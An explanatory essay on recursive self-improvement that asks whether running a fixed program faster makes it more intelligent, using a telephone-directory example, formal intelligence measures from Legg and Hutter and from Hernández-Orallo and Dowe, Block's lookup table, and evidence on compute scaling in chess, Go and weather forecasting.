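# Faster Execution and Better Algorithms in Recursive Self-Improvement: Does Speeding Up a Fixed Program Make It More Intelligent?

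## What is the difference between a faster program and a better one?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. Some researchers expect this process to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. An improved system can give the same answers sooner or give better answers. People disagree about whether giving the same answers sooner makes a system more intelligent, and part of the case for an intelligence explosion depends on this question.

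### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many accounts omit this condition, though Gizmodo quotes it.

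The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained how the loop starts. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better at design than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs.

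For the gains to stay the same size, each increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose instead that the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, even if the series runs forever.

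In Yampolskiy's account, a system improves itself recursively only if it becomes better at improving itself. A system that buys more memory of the type it already has will run better, but it does not meet this condition. It would have to engineer a faster type of memory. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction between a higher score on a task and a greater capacity to improve in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, and they treat recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion.

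This leaves open how the machine would surpass its designers. It could do a skilled engineer's year of work in an hour, or it could work at the engineer's pace and find designs no engineer would ever find. Good distinguished these strengths in a remark quoted on organism.earth, which gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. Chalmers calls runaway growth in speed a "speed explosion" and holds that it and an intelligence explosion could, in principle, each happen without the other.

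### Three ways to improve a name-lookup program

A program is the exact text of the instructions that a computer carries out. An algorithm is the method those instructions follow, so two programmers can write the same algorithm in two different languages. The input-output behaviour of a simple program is which answer it gives to each possible input, and its running time is how long it takes to give that answer. Because the time in seconds depends on the machine, computer scientists usually count elementary steps instead and ask how the count grows with the size of the input, often for the input of each size that takes the most steps.

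Suppose a program looks up telephone numbers in an alphabetical directory of 1,000,000 names. Given a name, it returns the number or reports that the name is missing. It starts at the top and compares the name with each entry until it finds a match, which is called a linear scan. The worst case takes 1,000,000 checks, and a name that is in the list takes about half as many on average. If each check takes a microsecond, the worst case takes a second.

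On a chip that is ten times faster, the program's worst case takes a tenth of a second, but it still makes the same million checks in the same order. This is an execution speed-up, which means the program performs the same computational steps in less time.

On the old chip, binary search can replace the linear scan. The new program checks the middle entry of the alphabetical list, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats this on what remains. Twenty halvings are enough for a million names, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The worst case falls from 1,000,000 checks to about 20, and every caller gets the same number as before. Binary search is an equivalent algorithm, a different program with the same input-output behaviour that needs fewer steps. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) uses nearly the same pair, binary search and brute search, as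 an example of two algorithms for one function.

The chip makes the search ten times faster however long the list is, while the gain from binary search grows with the list. At a billion names, the linear scan needs up to a billion checks and binary search about 30. But binary search needs a sorted list, and sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons, as many as twenty full scans, so the scan is the better choice for a handful of queries on an unsorted list. The two searches are also equivalent only if no name occurs twice. With two entries for Ann Hughes, the scan returns the first and binary search may return the second.

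Neither program finds a number for a caller who types "Ann Huges". The third improvement is a program that matches misspelt names. It counts the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the typed name into each entry, and returns the closest entry if it is near enough. This changes the behaviour, because the caller now gets a number where the earlier programs reported that the name was missing. The new program is also slow. For two ten-letter names, the standard method fills in a table of about a hundred cells, so a pass through the directory takes something like 100 million small steps.

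| Version | Steps at worst | Time at worst | "Ann Hughes" | "Ann Huges" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scan, old chip | 1,000,000 | 1 second | found | not found |
| Linear scan, chip ten times faster | 1,000,000 | 0.1 second | found | not found |
| Binary search, old chip | about 20 | 0.00002 second | found | not found |
| Misspelling match, old chip | about 100,000,000 | 100 seconds | found | found |

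(The times assume that every step takes one microsecond.) The most capable program in the table is also the slowest, taking a hundred times as long as the original, so answers can improve while speed falls. A change in behaviour can also make answers worse. A caller who wants a real Ann Huges, who isn't in the directory, now gets a stranger's number. Somebody therefore has to judge which answers are better, whereas a speed-up can be measured with a stopwatch.

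The phrase "better algorithm" is ambiguous because it can describe both binary search and the misspelling match. Yampolskiy writes that hardware improvements are likely to speed a system up, while novel algorithms are necessary if it is to become better at improving itself. But binary search was once a novel algorithm, and it only speeds up directory lookups. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy distinguishes efficiency, which means solving the same problems faster or with fewer resources, from a higher degree of intelligence. When an AI system is reported to have found a better algorithm, readers should therefore check whether it gives different answers or only produces the same ones more efficiently.

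### Where the borders are

There is no sharp line between running an algorithm faster and replacing it with an equivalent one. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures when two programs are the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder. The other subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 1071 and 462, the first version needs 3 divisions and the second needs 11 subtractions, and both return 21. The versions seem to be different algorithms, although the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction.

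The line between equivalent algorithms and changes in behaviour is exact, because two programs either give the same answer to every input or they do not. But Yanofsky notes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. For any program P, we can write a program A that prints 0 at once and a program B that runs P to the end and then prints 0. A and B behave identically exactly when P eventually finishes, and no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program finishes. Equivalence is still easy to prove for some pairs, such as the linear scan and binary search.

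Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proved that if rewriting rules never change what any program computes, no finite set of them can produce every equivalent of a given program, whatever the order or number of rewrites. If a finite set could, a computer could list all the equivalents by applying the rules repeatedly, and no computer can produce that list. A self-optimising program with a fixed set of such rules will therefore always miss some equivalent programs, though the theorem does not show that the missed programs are fast.

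For arguments about intelligence, the important distinction is the exact one between changes that alter a program's answers and changes that don't. A faster chip runs each step in less time, and binary search takes fewer steps than a linear scan, but neither changes the answers.

### Chains of steps, copies and deadlines

A user can also get more out of a program by running it on more machines. Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent steps runs. The checks in a binary search form such a chain, because each result determines where to check next. A thousand copies of the program can serve a thousand callers at once, but no caller gets an answer sooner. In a linear scan of a million names, the checks don't depend on each other, so a thousand processors can take a thousand names each and finish in a thousandth of the time. Compute, the amount of computation used, stays the same because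 the processors together still make a million checks. Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

So far every program has run to the end, but a user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment, and it tends to give a better answer the longer it has run. The misspelling match becomes an anytime algorithm if it records the closest name found so far. Suppose the caller will wait only ten seconds. In that time the program covers a tenth of the directory on the old chip and has probably not reached Ann Hughes, while on a chip ten times faster it covers the whole directory. The caller gets a better answer from the same program. Speeding up a program therefore doesn't change its answer to a fixed task with no deadline, but it can when there is a deadline. A system that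 keeps computing until its time runs out always has one.

### Systems that learn

A learning system raises a further difficulty, because it can give different answers to the same query on different days. Suppose the binary-search program starts to learn from its users. On Monday a caller types "Ann Huges", gets no result, and then types "Ann Hughes". The program stores the correction, and on Tuesday "Ann Huges" brings up the right number. If behaviour were just a table of queries and answers, the program's behaviour would have changed overnight, though nobody changed its instructions.

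We can define a system's input-output behaviour as the full rule that gives its output after any history of inputs. This rule includes how the system learns. The system's answer on Tuesday differs from Monday's because its history is longer, but the rule is the same. Programs p and q have the same behaviour if p(h) = q(h) for every possible history h. If they make random choices, the probabilities of their outputs must match. "The same program, only faster" then means a program that draws the same lessons from the same data.

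Comparing only today's answers would miss this. Imagine a second learning program that agrees with the first on every query today. When both receive the Hughes correction, the first stores that one pair of spellings, while the second generalises that callers tend to leave out an h and then also matches "Tomas" to "Thomas". The programs were never equivalent, but seeing the difference requires comparing their answers over a longer history of queries and corrections.

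The second program has greater sample efficiency, meaning it needs less data to learn something to a given standard. If callers drop an h in 500 different names, the first program needs 500 corrections and the second may need only one. Faster execution and equivalent algorithms cannot raise sample efficiency, because by definition they leave the system's answers after every history unchanged, and a system that learned more from the same data would give different answers.

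Compute efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance, and it can rise in two ways. Engineers may find an equivalent algorithm that does the same learning in fewer operations, or a learning method that gets more out of each example and so needs fewer examples. A tenfold gain in compute efficiency could come from either or both, and the figure alone does not show which.

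Under this definition of behaviour, a pure speed-up changes only how long a system takes. The faster system learns the same things from the same data as the slower one and gives the same answers after every history. Chalmers assumes at the outset that this difference in speed is not a difference in intelligence. In 2012, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked whether the faster of two agents that behave identically is more intelligent.

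## Does a definition of intelligence have to count speed?

Chalmers assumes without argument that more speed alone is not more intelligence. He calls the two "conceptually independent" in a single sentence, then turns to whether machines will design better machines. Under this assumption, a series of faster chips does not count as an intelligence explosion.

An argument by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), shows the appeal of leaving speed out of a definition of intelligence. However much we speed up a dog's thinking, the dog will never beat a decent human player at chess. It would have its usual thoughts more often, but none of them would be about chess. Hutter (2012) similarly says in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more than speeded-up worms. Someone who has learned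 tic-tac-toe well enough never to lose already plays perfectly, and a computer that picks the same moves in a nanosecond plays no better. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, computing speed could grow forever without any gain in intelligence.

Extra time is useless in both of these cases, because the dog still could not play chess and the perfect player has no better moves to find. The cases show only that speed sometimes adds nothing, which is a weaker claim than the one Chalmers assumes.

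### Speeding up the agent, its world or both

Hutter considers an agent that interacts with an environment and asks what happens when we speed up one or both. Suppose the agent is a doctor who receives one new test result an hour and spends the hour thinking about it. The environment consists of the laboratory, the patient and the disease.

If both speed up tenfold, a result arrives every six minutes, but the doctor also thinks ten times as fast, so each result still gets what feels to her like an hour of thought. She prescribes the same treatments in the same order. Without an outside clock to compare with, nothing has changed. Hutter extends this to a whole simulated society. Its inhabitants could detect a uniform speed-up only through a window onto the real world, where everything would seem to slow down, though the people there would seem no less clever. Chalmers doubts that any real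 speed-up would be so uniform, because some processes would probably keep their old pace. The inhabitants could then compare themselves with those processes.

Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the doctor down. She gets ten results for every hour she spends thinking, so she can base her decisions on more information. But she has less time to think about each result, and Hutter expects a limit to how much information an agent with limited compute can use or even search through.

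If only the doctor speeds up, she has ten hours to think about each result and long waits between them. Hutter expects her to become more reflective and to decide better. There may be a limit here too, since a single blood test supports only so many conclusions, but Hutter finds this limit much less clear.

| What runs ten times faster | Results per hour of the doctor's own thought | Hours of her thought per result |
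|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Doctor and environment | 1 | 1 |
| Environment only | 10 | 0.1 |
| Doctor only | 0.1 | 10 |

Whether the doctor has improved therefore depends on the clock we use. The fast doctor makes better decisions than the slow one when we compare them result by result, but she has less information than before for each hour of her own thinking. Hutter adds that many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which perform better with more compute, though some level off below the best possible performance on realistic learning problems. For these reasons, Hutter finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

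The fast doctor example tacitly assumes that she spends the extra hours thinking. If she went through the same reasoning as the slow doctor and then waited for the next result, she would prescribe exactly the same treatment, and the change would be a pure speed-up. If she keeps thinking, she gives different answers to the same results, so an observer at the bedside would see that her input-output behaviour has changed. Hutter's question about agents that behave identically concerns the pure speed-up. The passage suggests the answer is "no" but leaves the question open.

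In a reply to commentators, Chalmers concedes that the boundary is hard to draw, and an example in the reply shows why. He places a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years many levels beyond us, at least as far as we are beyond dogs. The example is meant to show what speed and numbers alone could do, even if nobody found a better algorithm than the ones human minds already use. If such a being is that far above us, it is hard to maintain that speed contributes nothing to intelligence.

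Chalmers suggests separating speed improvements from algorithmic improvements, which should be possible "reasonably well", and then stipulating which count as increases in intelligence. Binary search doesn't fit this division neatly, because it is an algorithmic improvement that gives the same answers sooner. But if we have to stipulate a definition, we can still compare the candidates by what each implies about particular cases.

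### A measure with no clock

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions from psychology and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula. In their model the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. This produces a history

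o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

and the agent, written π, is simply an input-output behaviour, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins the best it can do is always guess one head. A more complex agent keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

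The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do only one thing, and a simple program that keeps statistics on which actions pay off scores higher.

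The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also cannot be computed exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's true score. Neither problem affects how the measure treats speed, because the following argument works for any set of weights.

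Take two agents, p and q, with the same input-output behaviour. In any environment, the probability of a particular history is a product:

μ(o₁r₁) · p(a₁ | o₁r₁) · μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) · p(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) · …

Replacing p with q changes none of the factors, so the two agents have the same expected reward in every environment, and Υ(p) = Υ(q). This holds even if p takes a microsecond per action and q takes a century, because the formula has no term for time in seconds and the environment doesn't advance until the agent acts.

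The measure does reward learning in fewer turns. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment pays 2^(−k) on turn k if the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that collects every reward from turn 3 onwards gets a total of 1/4, while one that starts at turn 10 gets 1/512. Legg and Hutter call an agent that learns quickly in this way "data efficient", which means the same as sample-efficient.

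Such a measure penalizes an agent for extra actions but not for extra computation. Legg and Hutter remark that a system can solve a hard problem in the very long run without much intelligence, just by trying a vast number of solutions. Trying them out in the world lowers an agent's score because each attempt uses up a turn, but simulating the same attempts between two turns does not. The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction called AIXI that no computer can run, works this way. Before each action, it considers every computable environment it might be in and every future that might follow.

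Legg and Hutter object to definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, so a definition need not mention them. If someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent because they use so much computation. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not consider it more intelligent than a person because its brain is smaller. They still regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research,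 but separate from intelligence.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by the resources an agent uses. The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. Real agents face deadlines, but the formula assumes the environment waits indefinitely for the agent to act, so deadlines don't affect the score unless someone adds them to the formula.

### Putting time into the score

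A definition of intelligence can count speed without changing its formula. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that "no action" can be one of the agent's permitted actions, so that observations and rewards keep arriving while it thinks. Suppose a turn lasts a second. An agent that needs ten seconds to decide takes "no action" nine times before it acts, while a faster copy acts on the first turn. Their input-output behaviour is then different, and their scores can differ. Whether a fast and a slow agent "behave identically" therefore depends on whether taking no action counts as behaviour. But somebody has to choose how long a turn lasts, and a nanosecond, a second and a thousand years give different rankings. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that choosing a few seconds would build in a human timescale.

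They want the measure to include time for two reasons. If it doesn't, intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, because an exhaustive search through all possibilities might qualify as intelligent. And a system that quickly finds a reasonable action and improves it when given longer seems more adaptable than one that produces no action until a long time has passed.

Scoring speed fairly is harder than it looks. If every agent gets the same number of minutes and we add up the rewards, a dull agent that does slightly better than chance can win by making millions of moves. Averaging the reward per move removes that advantage but invites another trick. An agent can move at random until its average happens to be good, then stop and keep the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore reduce the number of moves that count while an agent sits idle. If it has made n moves in a session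 of length τ, the last of them at time t, the score is the average reward over the first n* moves, where

n* = n · t/τ, rounded down.

Suppose an agent makes ten moves in the first ten seconds of a 100-second session and then stops. Then n* = 1, and only its first move counts. If it instead makes one lucky move after one second and stops, n* = 0 and it gains nothing.

Their main proposal is an anytime test, which the examiner can stop at any moment for a rough score or continue for a more accurate one. It begins with a one-microsecond session in a very simple environment. Each later session uses a new environment and lasts 50% longer than the one before. The next environment is more complex after a good result and simpler after a bad one. The final score is the average over all sessions.

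This schedule favours speed heavily. A person who needs a second to make a move can do nothing in the first 35 sessions, which last about three seconds altogether, and scores zero in each. A five-minute test has about 46 sessions, so the person loses roughly three quarters of them. A copy of the person that ran a thousand times faster would lose only 18. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less the longer the test runs, but its effect shrinks slowly, because the sessions keep getting longer. Even a day-long test would have only about 60 sessions.

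They also describe a version that counts turns instead of seconds, which gives the same score to agents that behave identically at different speeds. For an unknown agent, they recommend using the timed version first and then the untimed one. The two scores together seem more informative than either alone, since an able but slow agent would do badly on the first and well on the second.

A timed test can also mismeasure intelligence, because it counts the time an agent needs to communicate its answer as well as the time it spends thinking. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, had lost the ability to speak and communicated slowly through a speech generator. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, observe that this would have held him back severely on a conventional intelligence test but is no reason to deny his intelligence.

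### Efficiency of other kinds

We can divide performance by the resources used instead of setting a deadline. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) introduced a measure of this kind, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence". *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) defines it as an agent's expected performance over a chosen range of goals and environments, normalised by the computational effort the agent uses on each goal. Goertzel treats time, memory and energy as a single resource.

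In the telephone directory example, if we count checks, binary search has a ratio up to 50,000 times that of the linear scan. A faster chip raises the ratio only if we count seconds. Suppose half of all callers misspell the name. The program that matches misspellings then finds twice as many numbers as the scan but takes about a hundred times as many steps, so its ratio is a fiftieth of the scan's. The more capable program therefore counts as the less intelligent one, which is a small example of the rat objection.

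*Efficiency Theory* (2011) suggests that intelligence is the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force. By this definition, the intelligence behind binary search belongs mostly to whoever invented it, although the paper allows that an efficient algorithm may itself exhibit intelligence in a narrow domain. A faster chip adds no intelligence, since brute force on a fast chip is still brute force. The definition suits self-improving systems quite well because it distinguishes a system that discovers binary search for itself, and so has done some design, from one whose owner moves it to new hardware. Looser definitions leave such cases undecided. For example, *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), equates general intelligence with "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" could refer to time, energy or data.

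Bounded optimality makes the machine part of the standard. Horvitz, in *Bounded optimality*, describes the aim as getting the highest expected utility from a reasoning system, given its hardware and the range of problems it faces. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the idea precisely. An agent is feasible for a machine M if some program running on M can produce it. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for M achieves a higher expected utility in the given environment. Unlike AIXI's standard, which no program can meet, this one is limited to the best that the machine allows.

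Suppose the callers who will wait only ten seconds do not care how much sooner the answer comes. On the old chip, the misspelling match has time to check only a tenth of the directory. A better program first uses binary search to find where the typed name would appear, then compares roughly 100,000 names around that point. It finds "Ann Hughes" for someone who types "Ann Huges", because the two names are close alphabetically, but it may fail a caller who gets the first letter wrong. On a chip ten times faster, the plain misspelling match has time to check every name and helps both callers. The best program for the old chip is therefore not the best for the new one. If we move it to the new chip unchanged, it answers sooner but falls short of what that chip makes possible. Bounded optimality measures how well a program uses its hardware, so the standard rises when the hardware improves.

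The AI researcher François Chollet also treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but in acquiring skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) relates the skill a system reaches across a range of tasks to the knowledge built into it and the experience it needed. A program that needed millions of practice games to become very good at chess may not be very intelligent in this sense. Chollet's formula measures experience as information, not time. A copy of the same learner running ten times faster is therefore no more intelligent, since it reaches the same skill from the same examples.

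The measures agree more about learning than about speed:

| Measure | Same program on a faster chip | Equivalent algorithm with fewer steps | Learning more from the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | same score | same score | higher |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, timed | higher | higher | higher, if it isn't much slower |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, counted in turns | same score | same score | higher |
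| Goertzel, with cost counted in steps | same score | higher | higher, if it doesn't cost many more steps |
| Chollet | same score | same score | higher |

The table assumes that the learning helps with the tasks in the test. A faster chip raises the score only if the measure counts seconds. Binary search also raises a score based on steps, although neither change affects the answers.

### The giant lookup table

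In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to be a problem for every measure of intelligence based on behaviour alone. It holds a table of sensible replies to everything a person might type in a conversation of limited length. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and decides whether it is human, but it never works anything out. If the judge may type 1,000 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys, there are 30^1000 possible messages, or about 10^1477, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

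Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table could count as intelligent. An agent with a very high score copes with a huge range of environments, and they "simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or a table. Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour, because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly" intelligent. Dowe instead proposed that a machine should pass the Turing test only if it also holds a compressed representation of the subject, which would rule out the table.

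The table is absurd because of its size, and it doesn't support counting speed, because it is very fast, at least in steps. If the entries are in alphabetical order, binary search finds the right one among 30^1000 in about 4,900 comparisons. A program that actually thought about the message would probably need far more, so a measure that rewarded agents only for using few steps would rank the table above that program.

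The computer scientist Scott Aaronson based a reply on the table's size in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Each additional character that the judge may type makes the table 30 times longer. A program that fits inside a real computer and can hold a long conversation must use resources that grow much more slowly, so it has to exploit regularities in language and in the world. For Aaronson, this difference in growth may separate the table from a thinking program, with no need to appeal to consciousness. The reply doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who could still say that the table would be intelligent if it existed. But it shows that good behaviour in a machine of realistic size is evidence of something better than a table, and it supports counting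 memory at least as much as counting time.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed itself matters to intelligence in his 1987 essay *Fast Thinking*, a reply to John Searle. Searle had imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. Dennett objected that Searle left out how slow this would be. At one step a second, a person would need almost 32 years to carry out a billion steps by hand. Dennett argued that a creature is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex its inner workings, if it can't work out what matters in a changing world in time to look after itself.

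This is a strong point about agents in a given world. But if the agent and its environment speed up together, as in Hutter's case, nothing changes, and the same is true if both slow down. The person in the room would cope well in a world where conversations, meals and predators were all just as slow. Dennett's argument requires an agent to keep pace with its surroundings, but it gives no reason to think that an agent that already does so becomes more intelligent with every further increase in speed.

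### Speed in human intelligence tests

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. A speed test consists of easy items, and the score depends on how many a person finishes in the time allowed. In a power test, the items get harder and time matters less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call power tests "potential tests". They write that intelligence tests are usually of this type, because a dull person seems unable to solve many difficult problems, however long they have. But typical IQ tests also have a fixed time limit, so speed indirectly affects the score.

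Some theories of human intelligence also include speed. Legg and Hutter recount that the psychologist Louis Thurstone listed "perceptual speed" as one of seven primary mental abilities, alongside reasoning and verbal comprehension. They also quote a statement in which 52 experts included the ability to "learn quickly" in intelligence. That phrase could mean learning in little time or learning from few examples, and a machine can do one without the other.

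Much of the evidence on mental speed concerns inspection time, the shortest glimpse someone needs to make a simple judgment reliably, such as which of two lines is longer. People who need less time tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the correlation is moderate and leaves most of the differences in scores unexplained. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a strong debate about this correlation.

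We can't infer from this kind of correlation whether speed alone makes people more intelligent, because quick people may also have better attention or memory. Nobody has doubled the speed of a person's brain while keeping everything else the same. The experiment is easy with a program, because an engineer can move it to a faster chip and compare the results.

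## When does running faster let a system solve what it could not solve before?

Within a time limit T, a program on a chip k times faster completes as many steps as it would on the old chip in a time of kT. So anyone can find out what a faster chip would do for a program by running it longer on the old one. Weather forecasters test their plans for new computers this way. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, explain that the US weather agency, NOAA, can let a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two. If the forecast improves, a computer twice as fast would improve it too.

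If no new input arrives while a program is working, a faster copy can find only what the slower one would eventually have found. Let q(n) be the quality of the program's answer after n steps. If the program runs at r steps per second until a deadline T, a k-fold speed-up changes the quality at the deadline from q(rT) to q(krT). The gain depends on whether q still rises between those two points.

### When more steps don't help

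The misspelling match takes 100 seconds to search the directory on the old chip. If a caller will wait two minutes, a faster chip only returns the same name sooner, because the program finishes before the deadline on either chip.

Other programs run forever but stop improving. Suppose a delivery firm's program plans a route by swapping two stops at a time, and keeps a swap only if it makes the route shorter. Eventually no single swap helps, even if a much shorter route exists several swaps away. From then on the program retests the same swaps, and a faster chip makes it retest them more often. It could find shorter routes if it sometimes started again from a random one, but that would require changing the program.

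A program may also lack information. If Ann Hughes has moved and the directory still lists her old number, no amount of computation will produce the new one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and could still lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Ord also doubts that unlimited computation would make today's AI systems excel at everything. Much of their recent progress came from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off where nobody has a clear way to grade the work.

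### A thousand times faster

Suppose a program can run a billion steps before its deadline, and a chip 1,000 times faster raises that to a trillion. How much larger a problem it can then solve depends on how quickly the number of steps needed grows with problem size.

| Method | Steps for size n | Largest n, old chip | Largest n, chip 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every item once | n | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
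| Compare every item with every other | n² | about 31,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Try every subset of the items | 2^n | 29 | 39 |
| Try every order of the items | n! | 12 | 14 |
| Look n moves ahead in a game, with 6 choices per move | 6^n | about 11.6 | about 15.4 |

For the method that compares every pair, the largest input grows by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times. For the method that tries every subset, each further item doubles the work, and 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. The gain is therefore ten items wherever the program started, and a chip a million times faster would add only twenty. In the game, each further move multiplies the work by six, so the program can look log 1,000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 moves deeper. (A fraction of a move means that the program follows some lines of play one move further than others.)

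A different algorithm can let the old chip solve larger problems than the faster chip could solve with the original algorithm. For example, a bookkeeper who receives a payment with no reference may want to know whether any set of unpaid invoices adds up to exactly that amount. Trying every subset works for up to 29 invoices on the old chip and 39 on the new one. The program could instead split 48 invoices into two halves of 24 and compute every possible total for each half, about 17 million per half. It then sorts both lists and runs through them from opposite ends, looking for one total from each that together equal the payment. Sorting takes most of the steps, around 800 million comparisons, so the old chip finishes within its limit of a billion steps. This method needs enough memory to hold 34 million totals, but it gives the same answer that trying every subset would give after 280 trillion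 steps.

The figure of six choices per move in a game also depends on an algorithm. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and with 35 choices a thousandfold speed-up would add fewer than two moves of lookahead. Chess programs do better by skipping moves that can't affect the decision. Once a program has found one reply that ruins a candidate move, it doesn't have to examine the other replies. At best, this pruning reduces 35 choices to an effective six or so, the square root of 35, and the program still picks a move as good as the one a full search would pick. Pruning can therefore double the extra depth gained from a faster chip.

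### Chess, Go and the weather

If every extra move of lookahead makes a program stronger by about the same amount, its strength should rise by a fixed amount each time its computing power grows tenfold. Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means a player can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had used a similar figure of 200 points when they planned their hardware. In Go, with data from 1990 onwards, the gain was 246 points.

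It is harder to tell how much of the progress came from speed. Computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. But programmers improved their software over the same decades in which computers got faster, so a correlation can't separate the two effects well. According to a study the paper mentions, a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100-megahertz computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later by examining 200 million positions a second. The 88 percent figure therefore probably overstates hardware's contribution.

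Weather forecasting is a clearer case of a deadline, since a forecast for tomorrow that takes two days to compute is useless. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. At that rate, a thousandfold speed-up would reduce the error by about one degree. The error was 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 in 2017. More accurate forecasts need much more computation because forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells, and halving the size of a cell in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The paper also reports gains in predicting how proteins fold, but from only five systems, which differed in method as well as in computing power.

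### The choice of scale

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear improvements. Ord warns that in chess this conclusion depends on the scale. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds. The chess result of 242 points per tenfold increase looks quite different on three reasonable scales:

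| Computing power | Gain in Elo | Points scored for each point lost to the original program | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |

Each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the second column, multiplies the third by four, and adds less and less to the last. All three columns describe the same games, so someone could make the returns to speed look impressive by citing the third column or poor by citing the last.

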